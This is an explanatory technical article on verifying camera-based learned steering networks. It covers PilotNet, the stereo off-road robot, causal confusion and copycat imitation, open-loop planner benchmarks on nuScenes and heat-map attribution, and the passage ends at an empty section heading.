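# Safety assurance of camera-based learned steering when the network's decision cues are unknown

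## Learned steering and the visual cues it could use

A neural network can learn to steer a car by imitating a driver. Engineers record images from a camera behind the windshield along with the driver's steering, and a training program adjusts the network until its output for each image is close to what the driver did. The engineers don't write rules about lane lines or kerbs. A learned steering controller is a network trained this way to turn camera images into a steering command or a short planned path. An end-to-end model is a single trained model that turns sensor data into driving output without separately specified perception and planning modules.

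Training does not specify what in the image the network should use. A road scene contains many cues, which are properties that carry information about where to steer, such as painted lines, the edge of the asphalt, and the car ahead. These mostly agree on an ordinary road, so a network can imitate the driver well using any of them, or using something that merely accompanied them in the recordings. A cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails when conditions change is called a shortcut. Whoever decides whether the car may go on the road would want to know if the network depends on one.

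Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification, and validation means checking that it does its job in real use. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its makers intend it for. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. With driver assistance, a human watches the road and must correct the system's mistakes, so the safety case can rely partly on that person. In driverless operation there is no such person, and the safety case has to cover everything in the ODD.

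Learned steering is difficult to verify because its specification has so little detail. In a modular lane-keeping system, an engineer can require the line detector to locate a line to within ten centimetres, and can test the detector alone. That test isn't possible for a network that learned only to match a driver's steering, because it has no separate line detector.

### How PilotNet turns an image into steering

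PilotNet, a research system from the chip maker NVIDIA, is a well-documented example of learned steering. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) described its first version, which was inspired by ALVINN, a small network that Dean Pomerleau trained to steer in 1989.

The network takes a single image from one front camera. Its first layer rescales the pixel values by a fixed formula. The next five layers are convolutional, which means they slide small filters across the output of the previous layer and record where certain patterns occur. Three fully connected layers then reduce the result to one number, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. On a straight road r is infinite, so 1/r is zero. A right-hand bend with a radius of 100 metres gives 0.01, and a left-hand bend with the same radius gives −0.01.

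Training minimises the mean squared error

L = (1/N) Σ (ŝᵢ − sᵢ)²

where sᵢ is the desired value of 1/r for image i, ŝᵢ is the network's output and N is the number of images. A procedure called backpropagation works out, for each of the roughly 250,000 adjustable weights, which small change would lower L. The program makes those changes and repeats the process many times. The formula has no term for lane paint or for any other cue, and any pattern in the pixels that lowers the error will do. Bojarski and colleagues add that no clean break separates the layers that extract features from those that control steering.

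By late March 2016 the group had collected about 72 hours of driving, most of it in central New Jersey, in sun, rain, fog and snow. They kept only the stretches in which the driver stayed in a lane, and included a higher proportion of curves than in ordinary driving. Human drivers rarely stray far from the middle of the lane, so the recordings hardly show how to get back there, and a network trained on them alone would slowly drift off the road. The group therefore added cameras to the left and right to capture the view from an off-centre car, and used software to warp the images to imitate other shifts and rotations. They labelled each image with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. The warping treats everything below the horizon as flat ground, which distorts poles, trees and other cars.

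On a typical drive from the office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. This is a striking result for so little data, but the car still needed a safety driver for the other 2%, or 72 seconds in every hour.

### What has changed since

NVIDIA first changed PilotNet's output from a steering angle to a path of 100 points, one metre apart, which a separate controller follows. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, explain that a steering angle does not determine a real car's path, which also depends on the vehicle, the road surface and the sideways slope. A single angle also does not show where the car is about to go. NVIDIA changed the training target too, from the driver's own track to the lane centre marked by human labellers. Early PilotNet drove about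 10 km on a highway between human takeovers, while the best version of 2020 averaged about 500 km.

Other groups changed the network's input. Chi and Mu (2017), in *Deep Steering*, objected that PilotNet treats each frame alone even though driving unfolds over time. Their network takes clips of 15 frames, along with the speed, torque and wheel angle from the previous step. Most current research models go further in the same direction. The model in *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) takes four frames from each of several cameras, the car's past path and a route command, and outputs eight points covering the next four seconds. *AutoE2E* (2026) describes a planner that uses six cameras, map images and 6.4 seconds of motion history. Leaner designs include *SUV* (2026), which uses past frames from one front camera, and *HEAT* (2026), which plans from surround-view images of a single instant. Tesla's planned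 robotaxi, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*, has eight cameras and no lidar (laser ranging) or radar.

Scale and training method have also changed. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model built around a language model, was trained on about 80,000 hours of the company's driving data. That is over a thousand times PilotNet's 72 hours. Training no longer minimizes squared error on a steering value. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that Alpamayo's language part learns to reproduce written explanations of driving decisions, while its action part learns to turn random noise step by step into the recorded driver's motion. The explanations name causes, but the path may not depend on them, because the action part has access to the language part's internal record of the images as well as of the words.

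### The candidate cues and where they fail

Lane paint is the most direct cue because it shows the car's position in the lane and the curve of the road ahead. It fails when the paint is worn or covered by snow, when roadworks leave old and new lines side by side, or when a seam in the asphalt looks like a line. Bojarski and colleagues show a highway bridge near their office where they expected a system of hand-written rules to work, and a patched stretch of road 50 metres further on where they expected it to fail.

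On roads without painted markings, a network can steer by the edge of the road, such as a kerb, a strip of grass or a change from asphalt to gravel. PilotNet drove on unmarked roads, so painted markings cannot have been its only cue. The heat maps in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) highlighted grass verges, bushes and the bases of parked cars. Snow hides road edges, car parks lack them, and a hard shadow can look like one.

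Perspective works at longer range. The two sides of a straight road converge in the image, and the point where they meet gives the road's direction. On flat ground, perspective also gives distance, because a point on the road at distance Z appears y = fh/Z pixels below the horizon, where h is the height of the camera and f is the focal length of the lens in pixels. With f = 1,000 pixels and h = 1.5 m, a point 30 m ahead lies 50 pixels below the horizon. If the nose of the car dips by one degree under braking, the image shifts by about 17 pixels, and a calculation that still uses the old horizon puts the same point at 46 m. A hill can cause a similar error.

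Other vehicles are useful cues where the road surface is hard to see. A car ahead shows where the lane goes, and a row of parked cars marks the side of a street. But the car ahead may take an exit, and late at night there may be no other cars.

Visual motion, or optical flow, is the movement of image points between successive frames. When a camera moves straight ahead, these points move outward from the spot it is heading for, so their motion indicates the direction of travel. Optical flow also indicates the time to contact. An object of width W at distance Z appears w = fW/Z pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. If the gap closes at a constant speed V, the image widens at fWV/Z² pixels per second. Dividing the width by this rate cancels f and W and leaves Z/V, the time to contact. An object 60 pixels wide that grows at 30 pixels per second is therefore 2 seconds away,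 whether it is a nearby motorcycle or a more distant truck.

The weakness of visual motion as a cue is that it is hard to measure accurately. Over a tenth of a second, that object grows by only about 3 pixels, and a one-pixel error moves the estimate to roughly 1.5 or 3 seconds. Over half a second, it grows by about 12 pixels, so the same error changes the estimate much less. Visual motion is absent when nothing moves relative to the camera, small near the point straight ahead, and hard to measure on bare asphalt or in fog.

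Disparity is the difference in an object's image position between two cameras side by side. It follows

d = fB/Z

where B is the distance between the cameras. With f = 1,000 pixels, B = 0.3 m and Z = 30 m, the disparity is 10 pixels. A measurement of 9 pixels would put the object at 33 m and one of 11 pixels at 27 m, so a one-pixel error shifts the distance by about 3 m. The error grows with the square of the distance: at 60 m the disparity is down to 5 pixels, and one pixel is worth about 12 m. Range is only part of the trouble. LeCun, Muller and colleagues (2005), in *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, list tall grass, water surfaces and repeating textures among the things that make stereo unreliable outdoors. Four years later Hadsell, Ben and colleagues (2009), in *Learning long‐range vision for autonomous off‐road driving*, still called stereo obstacle detection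 "short range and prone to failure".

A network can use the car's motion history (its recent speed, position and steering) as a cue, though it contains no view of the road. Steering usually changes slowly, so the current steering angle is a good predictor of the next one. A network can therefore learn to copy past motion, which fails where steering has to change, such as at the start of a bend.

No such list can be complete, because a network may pick up regularities that no engineer thought of. PilotNet's history includes several possible examples. Before a trade show in Las Vegas in January 2017, the PilotNet group trained the car on recordings made on the demonstration course during a rainy spell. The car drove worse when the sun came out, and it failed to stay in its lanes when the fencing and banners around the course changed. New recordings and retraining on site fixed both problems.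 Bojarski and colleagues do not isolate what the network had been using, but banners should not affect lane keeping. They also recall an earlier robot that seemed to steer towards the sun whenever it was low. In 2019 they found that some of their networks were steering by distortions left by the image-warping software, including pixel-level traces invisible to people.

### What the inputs alone settle

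A trained network computes its output from its inputs, so a cue that leaves no trace in the inputs cannot affect the steering. This rules out some cues without an experiment. The 2016 version of PilotNet received one frame at a time and kept no memory of earlier ones. If a stationary obstacle and a rapidly approaching one produced the same image, the steering output would be the same for both. The network therefore could not use visual motion, nor could it use binocular disparity, since it received images from a single camera. The data-collection car had three cameras, but this makes no difference because each training example was a single image.

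The table applies this reasoning to systems from 2005 to 2026. The details for Epona, a model that plans from a front camera, come from *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a dataset paper that lists the inputs of several models.

| System | Source | Images | Motion history as numbers | Cues ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-road robot | LeCun and colleagues | one left-right pair | no | visual motion, motion history |
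| PilotNet (2016) | Bojarski and colleagues | one frame, one camera | no | visual motion, disparity, motion history |
| Deep Steering | Chi and Mu | 15 frames, one camera | yes | disparity |
| HEAT | *HEAT* | several cameras, one instant | no | visual motion, motion history |
| SUV | *SUV* | several frames, one camera | current state only | disparity |
| Epona | *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* | 10 frames, one camera | yes | disparity |
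| Qwen-Drive-1.0 | *Qwen-Drive-1.0* | 4 frames per camera | yes | none of these |
| AutoE2E | *AutoE2E* | 8 frames from each of six cameras | yes | none of these |

Surround cameras point in different directions, so they provide disparity only where their views overlap, which is often a narrow strip. Depth is still available without disparity, because a moving camera captures the scene from successive positions, and perspective gives depth from a single image. Motion blur may also hint at speed in a single frame.

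The visual cues a network could use also depend on the cameras installed. Alpamayo can accept several cameras, but in the tests for *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) it ran with a single front camera, four frames and 1.6 seconds of motion history. It had no disparity between cameras to use, so the tests don't show whether it would use disparity in a car with more than one camera.

When the inputs include two cues, the network's design does not show whether it uses one or both. With the same design, a two-camera network may learn to compare the two images, or it may learn weights that give the second image almost no influence.

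### The robot with two cameras

The off-road robot is an unusually good test of this, because its builders favoured disparity and then looked for it. The robot, DAVE, was a radio-controlled truck about 50 cm long, built under a contract with the US defence research agency DARPA. It drove at about 2 metres a second and was meant to go straight until an obstacle appeared, then steer around it. The network took a pair of images, each 149 by 58 pixels, from two cameras mounted 110 mm apart, and output one value for left and one for right. LeCun and colleagues kept the horizontal resolution higher than the vertical to preserve disparity. Of the six feature maps in the first layer, four took input from both images and could learn to compare positions between them.

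They write only that such filters can help in estimating distance, "possibly by estimating disparities", and the 2005 paper reports no comparison with a one-camera network. The training data give some reason to doubt that the network uses disparity. The human driver steered through video goggles that showed only one camera's picture, so every example of correct steering was produced without stereo vision. A second reason is that distant obstacles produce little disparity. With a field of view of about 100 degrees and images that small, the focal length f is about 67 pixels (assuming a lens without distortion), so an obstacle 9 metres away has a disparity of less than one pixel, compared with nearly 4 pixels at 2 metres.

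An earlier project report, Net-Scale Technologies' *Autonomous Off-Road Vehicle Control Using End-to-End Learning* (2004), compares steering with one camera and with two. The one-camera network had the same size and structure as the two-camera network, but one camera fed both inputs. After seven passes through the training data, the two-camera network agreed with the driver's choice of left, straight or right on 64.2% of the test frames, and the one-camera network on 62.8%. A third network received one image plus the difference between the two. After fifteen passes it scored 63.6%, compared with 64.1% for the two-camera network and 62.7% for the one-camera network. This ordering is consistent with the second camera helping a little, but the evidence is weak because each comparison has only one score per network and the test frames came in long runs of near-identical images.

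To test how much 3-D information, if any, the two-camera network was using, the team placed various objects in front of the robot in rooms and hallways and compared that network with the one-camera network. The two mostly behaved alike. When the team constructed situations in which avoiding the obstacle required 3-D information, the two-camera network did well and the one-camera network failed. Net-Scale Technologies took this as empirical proof that the two-camera network had learned to extract depth from the camera pair and used it when necessary. The report does not give the number of scenes or trials.

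The constructed scenes make it likely that the network could use disparity, but they do not show how often it did so among the trees and rocks it had trained on. The test scores do not show this either, because they compare two networks that each learned from their own inputs. A small difference in scores means that the task rarely needs a second camera, but the two-camera network may well use disparity even when it does not need to. Answering the question requires measuring cue reliance, the degree to which changing one cue, with the others held fixed, changes the steering output. To do this, the team would have had to run the trained two-camera network outdoors, alter the disparity in its input images, and record how the steering changed.

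## Why good test scores do not reveal the cue

Developers usually test a learned steering controller on recordings kept out of training. They run the network on each image and measure how far its output is from what the driver did. A low error means the network imitates the driver well in scenes like the recorded ones, but it does not show which cue the network relies on. If two cues agree in nearly every test scene, a network that relies on one will steer almost exactly like a network that relies on the other and get almost the same score.

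Suppose that one network steers by the lane paint and another follows the car ahead. When the cues agree, both networks have a squared error of 1. When they conflict, because the car ahead is taking an exit, the lane-paint network still has an error of 1 but the car-following network has an error of 100. If conflicts make up a share p of the test scenes, the car-following network's average error is

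(1 − p) × 1 + p × 100 = 1 + 99p

The average is about 1.1 when 0.1% of scenes contain conflicts and 20.8 when 20% do. The lane-paint network averages 1 in both tests.

A larger test set of the same kind would not help much. It would show with more certainty that an average error of 1.1 is worse than 1.0, but a network that used the right cue slightly less precisely could also average 1.1. If a lane-paint network had an error of 1.2 in every scene, a developer who went by the average would choose the car-following network, which takes the wrong exit. Training has the same weakness because it minimises the same average over recordings with equally few conflicts. Scoring the conflict scenes separately would reveal the difference (an error of 1 against 100), but only someone who has already thought of both cues can pick out those scenes.

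### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different networks with about the same error on test data from the same source as the training data. Arbitrary details decide which of these networks it returns, such as the random seed, a number that fixes the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. The networks may behave very differently on data from another source.

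Underspecification differs from the case where a shortcut is the best predictor in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer network that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have used information outside the image, so a network that ignored them would have lost accuracy. Every well-trained network would share that fault. With underspecification, a sound network could score just as well, but the developer may not get it, and two runs of the same training program can produce networks with different faults.

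To look for underspecification, the group trained networks for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records using production-grade procedures. They varied only choices that left the ordinary test score unchanged, such as the random seed, and then gave the networks stress tests. Some of these tests compared subgroups of the data, some used data that differed from the training data in a chosen way, and some changed one thing in an input and recorded the effect on the output. The group counted only differences between networks as underspecification, because a uniform drop in performance could simply mean that the new data were harder. They found such differences in every application, though none of the applications was driving. Their findings also suggest that a developer can require the right behaviour without giving up ordinary test performance.

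Differences between seeds also appear in driving. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained a network twelve times with different seeds to drive in the CARLA simulator from one camera image, the car's speed and a route command. Its success rate in dense traffic varied by up to 42% between seeds. When they started from weights already trained on ordinary photographs, this variation fell from 23% to 4% in an empty town, but only from 42% to 38% in dense traffic.

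Codevilla and colleagues also compared two networks that differed only in their random seed. One braked less readily and was more likely to hit the vehicle in front. The other crashed less, but it often stopped when nothing was in the way and ran out of time. They did not isolate the cues behind the two driving styles, so the networks may have used different cues or the same cues to different degrees. Either way, a safety test of one network would have been a poor guide to the other.

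### Networks that repeat the car's past motion

The car's own past motion is the clearest example in driving of a misleading cue that can still produce a good score. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) introduces the problem with an imaginary car whose camera sees both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on the recordings can predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian in the road. When the network drives, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so the network may never start to brake. If the engineers cover the dashboard, the network has to learn from the pedestrian instead.

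Held-out recordings can't expose this fault, because a human operates the brake in those too. The tests described so far are open-loop, meaning that they compare a network's outputs with recorded driving. The light depends on the network's own earlier decisions only in a closed-loop test, where the outputs move the car and change what the network sees next.

De Haan and colleagues called the failure causal misidentification, or causal confusion, and reproduced it in five simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, controlling a one-legged hopping robot, and playing three Atari games. For each task, they trained pairs of networks with the same design on the same demonstrations. One network in each pair also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol on the game screen. All the networks reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. When the networks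 performed the tasks themselves, those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or never matched them. In Pong, the network with the symbol had lower held-out error but earned fewer points.

De Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment that Dequan Wang and colleagues ran in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Two networks with the same design learned to drive from overhead images, and one also received the car's past positions. Perplexity measures how badly a network predicts the demonstrator's actions on held-out data, so lower is better.

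| Measure | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out perplexity | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The margins on interventions and collisions are wide, but all three driving measures favour the network with the worse test score.

A network can learn to copy past motion even if it isn't given the motion as numbers. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) points out that two successive frames are often enough to work out the last action. For example, suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds and then drives for 30 seconds, while a camera takes ten frames per second. A network that always repeats the driver's last action is right in all but one of the 600 frames. Its only mistake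 comes when the light turns green, and in a closed-loop test the car would never start moving. In the terms of the worked example, the two cues (the last action and the traffic light) conflict in less than 0.2% of the frames.

Wen and colleagues expected imitators to copy the previous action wherever an expert's actions change slowly and the inputs reveal that action. They tested this on six simulated robots, giving each network the joint positions from two successive moments. They used a second network to predict each robot's next action from its previous nine. Copying should make the imitators' actions easier to predict than the expert's, and they were easier to predict in all six tasks. For the hopping robot, the prediction error was 0.00860 for the expert and 0.00107 for the imitator. The imitators whose actions were easiest to predict relative to the expert's also tended to perform worst.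 A walking robot kept one knee straight until it fell over, and some running robots never started to move. Both conditions for copying also hold for a car whose network receives several frames, although the simulated robots had no cameras.

Even a network that receives a single image can copy past motion if it also receives the car's speed, as Codevilla and colleagues' network did. In their training data, a stationary car almost always stays stationary in the next instant, so low speed predicts an untouched throttle. The trained network sometimes stopped and did not start again, which they called the inertia problem. They counted a drive as an inertia failure if the car had stood still without using the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out.

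In a study that compared 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, the share of such failures rose with the amount of training data. Most of the best results came from networks trained on only 10 hours. The extra recordings came from the same simulated town and added routine driving faster than unusual scenes. The networks also reacted better to cars whose model and colour were more common in the training data. More data of the same kind can therefore strengthen a shortcut, though a larger and more varied collection of real driving might not do so.

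### Planners that score well without a camera

Copying matters more because the usual benchmarks do not penalise it. For several years, many researchers compared planners (networks that output a short path) on nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 recorded driving scenes. They usually measured the average distance in metres between the planned path and the driver's path over the next three seconds, and the percentage of planned paths that would hit another road user.

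*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that receives no images. Its input is 21 numbers: the car's position and heading at four past moments, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. Its average error was 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD, which uses cameras as well as the car's motion, and 1.03 m for UniAD, another camera-based planner.

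Zhai and colleagues added the inputs one at a time. With past positions and headings alone, the error was 0.97 m. Adding acceleration reduced it to 0.49 m, then velocity to 0.35 m and the command to 0.29 m. The command contains a little information about the correct answer, because the team followed the usual practice of setting it to "left" or "right" if the recorded car moved more than two metres sideways in the next three seconds.

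The planner without a camera collided in 0.19% of cases, compared with 0.14% for VAD. Zhai and colleagues noted that this difference amounts to two or three of the 4,819 test samples. They called their planner an "impractical toy" and offered it as evidence about the benchmark. The collision measure also divided the road into half-metre squares, which were so coarse that about 2% of the human driver's own paths counted as collisions.

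Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, rescored several planners with a single implementation of the measures. They withheld past positions from Ego-MLP, their own planner without a camera, because they thought those positions might leak part of the answer. They also scored a rule that keeps the car going straight at its current speed, and added a new measure, the percentage of planned paths that cross a kerb or other road boundary. In the table, "vehicle state" means figures such as the car's speed and acceleration.

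| Planner | Cameras | Vehicle state | Average error (m) | Collisions (%) | Boundary crossings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | yes | no | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| UniAD | yes | yes | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD | yes | no | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| VAD | yes | yes | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| Ego-MLP | no | yes | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| Straight on at current speed | no | yes | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |

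The camera-based planners match Ego-MLP on average error and collisions only if they also receive the vehicle state. Li and colleagues attribute this to the recordings, 73.9% of which show straight driving, where continuing as before is nearly always right. The new measure separates the planners better because a car that ignores the road will eventually fail to follow a bend.

Li and colleagues changed the inputs of the trained VAD planner to test whether it depended mostly on its cameras or on vehicle state. With blank images, it could no longer detect anything, but its average error rose only from 0.37 m to 0.46 m. With normal images, the error was 6.16 m when the speed was set to zero and 208 m when it was set to 100 metres per second.

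The speed results are less alarming than they look, because a planner needs the car's speed to work out where it will be in three seconds. When the speed input was zero, VAD planned to stay almost where it was, so the 6.16 m error is roughly the distance the real car went on to cover. The blank-image results are more worrying, because speed and acceleration cannot show where the road bends. Without images, boundary crossings rose by half, from 2.47% to 3.71%, so the cameras did affect the path, but the average error barely changed.

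In another experiment, the planner with the lower average error was less safe on bends. Li and colleagues trained a simple camera-based planner without vehicle state, then trained it again with the added task of mapping the road. The map task raised the average error from 0.55 m to 0.96 m, but it cut boundary crossings from 4.26% to 2.60% and collisions during turns from 2.25% to 0.78%. The new measure, the rate of boundary crossings, can also mislead. VAD with its speed set to zero had the lowest rate in the study, 1.23%, because a path that covers little or no distance rarely crosses a kerb.

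Researchers changed later benchmarks in response to these findings. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) reports boundary crossings alongside the older measures and adds closed-loop drives in CARLA. A survey, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), treats open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators because they can hide failures that appear once the network's outputs control the car. It lists a newer Waymo dataset whose Rater Feedback Score takes human preferences into account.

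Newer planners, such as those in *SparseWAM* (2026) and *Auto-JEPA* (2026), still receive the car's current state or past positions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) examines a planner in which one internal signal mixes the route, past motion and visual evidence before the network proposes any paths. There are good reasons to provide the car's speed, but doing so means copying remains possible in current designs.

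### Attempts to remove the shortcut

The simplest remedy is to withhold the history. This helped in Grand Theft Auto, where the network without past positions drove farther and crashed less. But history also contains information that a driver needs, such as how fast the car ahead is approaching. Wen and colleagues' running robot earned a reward of 820 with two successive observations and −38 with one. A compromise is to hide the history at random during training, so that the network can't depend on it completely. De Haan and colleagues found that this helped in some tasks, but less than their own method did. In Wen and colleagues' tests, it did worse on five of the six robots than leaving the history in.

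Codevilla and colleagues tried to reduce the network's reliance on the speed input. They trained the image layers to predict the car's speed as well as the controls, so that the network would learn visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as free space, curves and traffic lights. In a new town with new weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still stopped and did not start again, and the researchers did not consider the method a final solution. It may also leave the shortcut partly in place, because a network that can estimate the car's speed from the image could copy that estimate instead of the speed input.

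Wen and colleagues trained an imitator to discard only the information about the previous action that does not help predict the next one. An encoder condenses the observations into a few features, and a decoder turns these features into an action. During training, a third network learns to recover the previous action from the features, and the encoder learns to prevent this. The third network also receives the correct next action as input, so the encoder is not rewarded for removing information that the two actions share. A further penalty limits how much information the features can carry.

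The full method raised the hopping robot's reward from 293 to 1,086 and the walking robot's from 592 to 1,296, though the experts earned 1,780 and 2,428. A version without the information penalty had about ten times the error of ordinary imitation on held-out hopping demonstrations (0.00948 against 0.00089), yet it earned more than twice the reward, at 683, so the test score did not show which policy would perform better. Wen and colleagues also checked for the shortcut directly. Adding the encoder's features to the next action did not make the previous action easier to predict, so the encoder had removed the extra information about the previous action. This is good evidence that one known shortcut had gone, at least for that robot. With camera images, the group had not yet improved performance significantly.

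De Haan and colleagues searched for the right inputs by experiment. If an observation has n separate parts, the network could use any of 2ⁿ subsets of them. They trained one network to work with any subset, ran it with different subsets, and kept the parts that went with high rewards. In the hill-climbing and hopping tasks, this recovered the true causes within tens of trials. In Pong, it kept the ball and paddles and discarded the symbol for the previous action. This comes close to showing that the network uses the right cue, but the image must first be divided into parts that each stand for one thing. When the group deliberately mixed the inputs of the hill-climbing task, performance fell. A road scene is much harder to divide up. The search would also have to happen in simulation, because a car on a public road can't try out dozens of wrong subsets.

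Other methods need additional experiments or data. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, vary the state in which a system starts to find out which inputs they can safely hide. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influenced the expert, and apply it to a balancing pole and a simple robot arm. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of human gaze to guide the network's training. Gaze can show that a person looked at a lane line, but not whether they used its position, curve or motion across the image.

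Of the recent remedies for driving, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, offer one of the more ambitious. They are concerned with contexts that make two things occur together without one causing the other. If other cars brake mostly at junctions, for example, a planner may learn to slow down at every junction, even an empty one. A standard correction from causal statistics, called backdoor adjustment, is

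P(Y | do(S)) = Σ P(Y | S, z) P(z)

Here S is what the planner has detected, Y is the outcome, z is the context, and do(S) means setting S from outside rather than observing it. The sum runs over all contexts. Suppose the driver slows for a braking car 95% of the time at junctions and 75% of the time elsewhere. If 90% of the recordings with a braking car come from junctions, the raw average is 93%. If junctions make up only 20% of all driving, the adjusted average is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 75% = 79%. The adjustment weights each context by its share of all driving, so junctions don't dominate the estimate.

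A real planner has no list of contexts, so Tang and colleagues made one. They ran a trained VAD planner over the training set and grouped its internal descriptions of objects, roads and other road users into 19 clusters to stand in for z. They then trained a new planner with modules that subtract what the context alone would predict. On nuScenes, the average error fell from 0.74 m for the small version of VAD to 0.54 m, and collisions fell from 0.44% to 0.11%. During turns, the error fell from 1.07 m to 0.69 m. In Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulator, the success rate rose from 14.18% to 19.42%. DriveMoE, a competing planner, reached 48.64%.

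Tang and colleagues also repeated the speed test. With the speed input set to zero, the small VAD's error rose from 0.74 m to 6.94 m, and CausalVAD's rose from 0.54 m to 4.80 m. They take the smaller increase as evidence that CausalVAD depends less on its own motion, but both errors grew about ninefold. The advantage is clearer at 100 metres per second, where the small VAD's error was about 25 times its normal value and CausalVAD's about 11 times. The method's modest benefit at zero speed is not surprising, because its causal diagram covers images, objects, roads and other road users but has no separate entry for the car's measured speed.

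The correction also works only as well as the 19 clusters capture the contexts that mattered, and nobody knows all of those contexts. The gains in turns and in closed-loop driving suggest that CausalVAD uses the road scene better than the planner it started from. But the speed test changed a number and left the images unchanged, so it cannot show whether the planner follows the lane paint, the kerb or the car ahead.

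## Heat maps of where the network looks

A speed input is easy to set to zero because it is a single number. An image has thousands of pixels, so engineers who want to know which parts matter usually start with a heat map, a copy of the image in which bright colours mark the regions that most influence the steering. An attribution method produces the map by assigning each part of the input a share in the output. These methods differ in how they measure influence, and some hardly measure it.

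### How the map is computed

Bojarski and colleagues built their method for PilotNet on the activations of its five convolutional layers. An activation is the number that a filter produces at one location, and it is large where the filter's pattern occurs. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a feature map. A program combines these grids as follows:

1. In each layer, it averages the feature maps, which leaves one grid per layer.
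2. It enlarges the top layer's grid to the size of the grid below, spreading each value evenly over the area that the filters covered.
3. It multiplies the two grids, location by location.
4. It enlarges the product to the size of the next grid down, multiplies again, and repeats this until it reaches the input image.
5. It rescales the result to run from 0 to 1 and lays it over the camera image.

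The lower layers have fine detail but respond to almost any edge, while the upper layers are more selective but coarse. Suppose a lane line and a branch both have an average activation of 0.8 in one layer, but the layer above has 0.9 at the line and 0.1 at the branch. Multiplying the two layers gives 0.72 for the line and 0.08 for the branch, so the line stays bright and the branch fades.

This calculation leaves out the three fully connected layers, which turn the features into a steering value. Replacing the weights in those layers with random numbers would make the steering nonsense but leave the heat map unchanged. The map shows where the convolutional layers are active, but finding out whether that activity affects the steering requires a separate test.

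Gradient methods start from the output instead. If x is the image and f(x) is the steering value, the map is

h(x) = ∂f(x)/∂x

which gives, for each pixel, how much the steering would change if that pixel changed slightly. The gradient depends on every layer, including the last three. It can also fluctuate sharply between nearly identical images, so a method called SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image, computes the map, and averages the results over many noisy copies. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, used 20 copies. A gradient describes only small changes, though. Slightly brightening a lane line may have no effect on the steering even if erasing the line would send the car off the road.

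### The PilotNet study

In the examples Bojarski and colleagues published, the heat map highlighted dashed and solid lane lines but not a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. It also highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle, although the group believed no such vehicle had appeared in the training data.

The group then tested whether the highlighted regions control the steering. They took the pixels where the heat map exceeded a threshold and widened these regions by 30 pixels, because each location in an upper layer draws on a broad patch of the image. They shifted only the widened regions sideways, then only the rest of the image, and then the whole image. For each shift, they recorded the median change in the predicted 1/r over 200 images.

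Shifting the highlighted regions changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect. This test is far better evidence than the heat map alone because it measured how changing the image affected the steering.

The test would be more convincing if Bojarski and colleagues had reported how much of the image the widened regions covered. If those regions covered most of the road, shifting them would be much like shifting the whole image. Shifting equally large regions chosen at random would have been a useful comparison. A median also hides exceptions, so it could have looked reassuring even if the network had followed the background in 40 of the 200 images.

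In *End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and colleagues (2018) at the car-parts maker Valeo applied the same attribution method to a similar network trained on open-road driving in the Paris region. The maps highlighted road markings and road borders, and after extra training on a test track they also highlighted traffic cones. The group ran no shifting test but compared different crops of the image. A wider, less cropped view led to about 80% more interventions in their simulator. They suggest that a network learns better from only the useful part of the image. Cropping also gives more certainty than any heat map, because the network can't use parts of the image it never receives.

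### Attention and a causal filter

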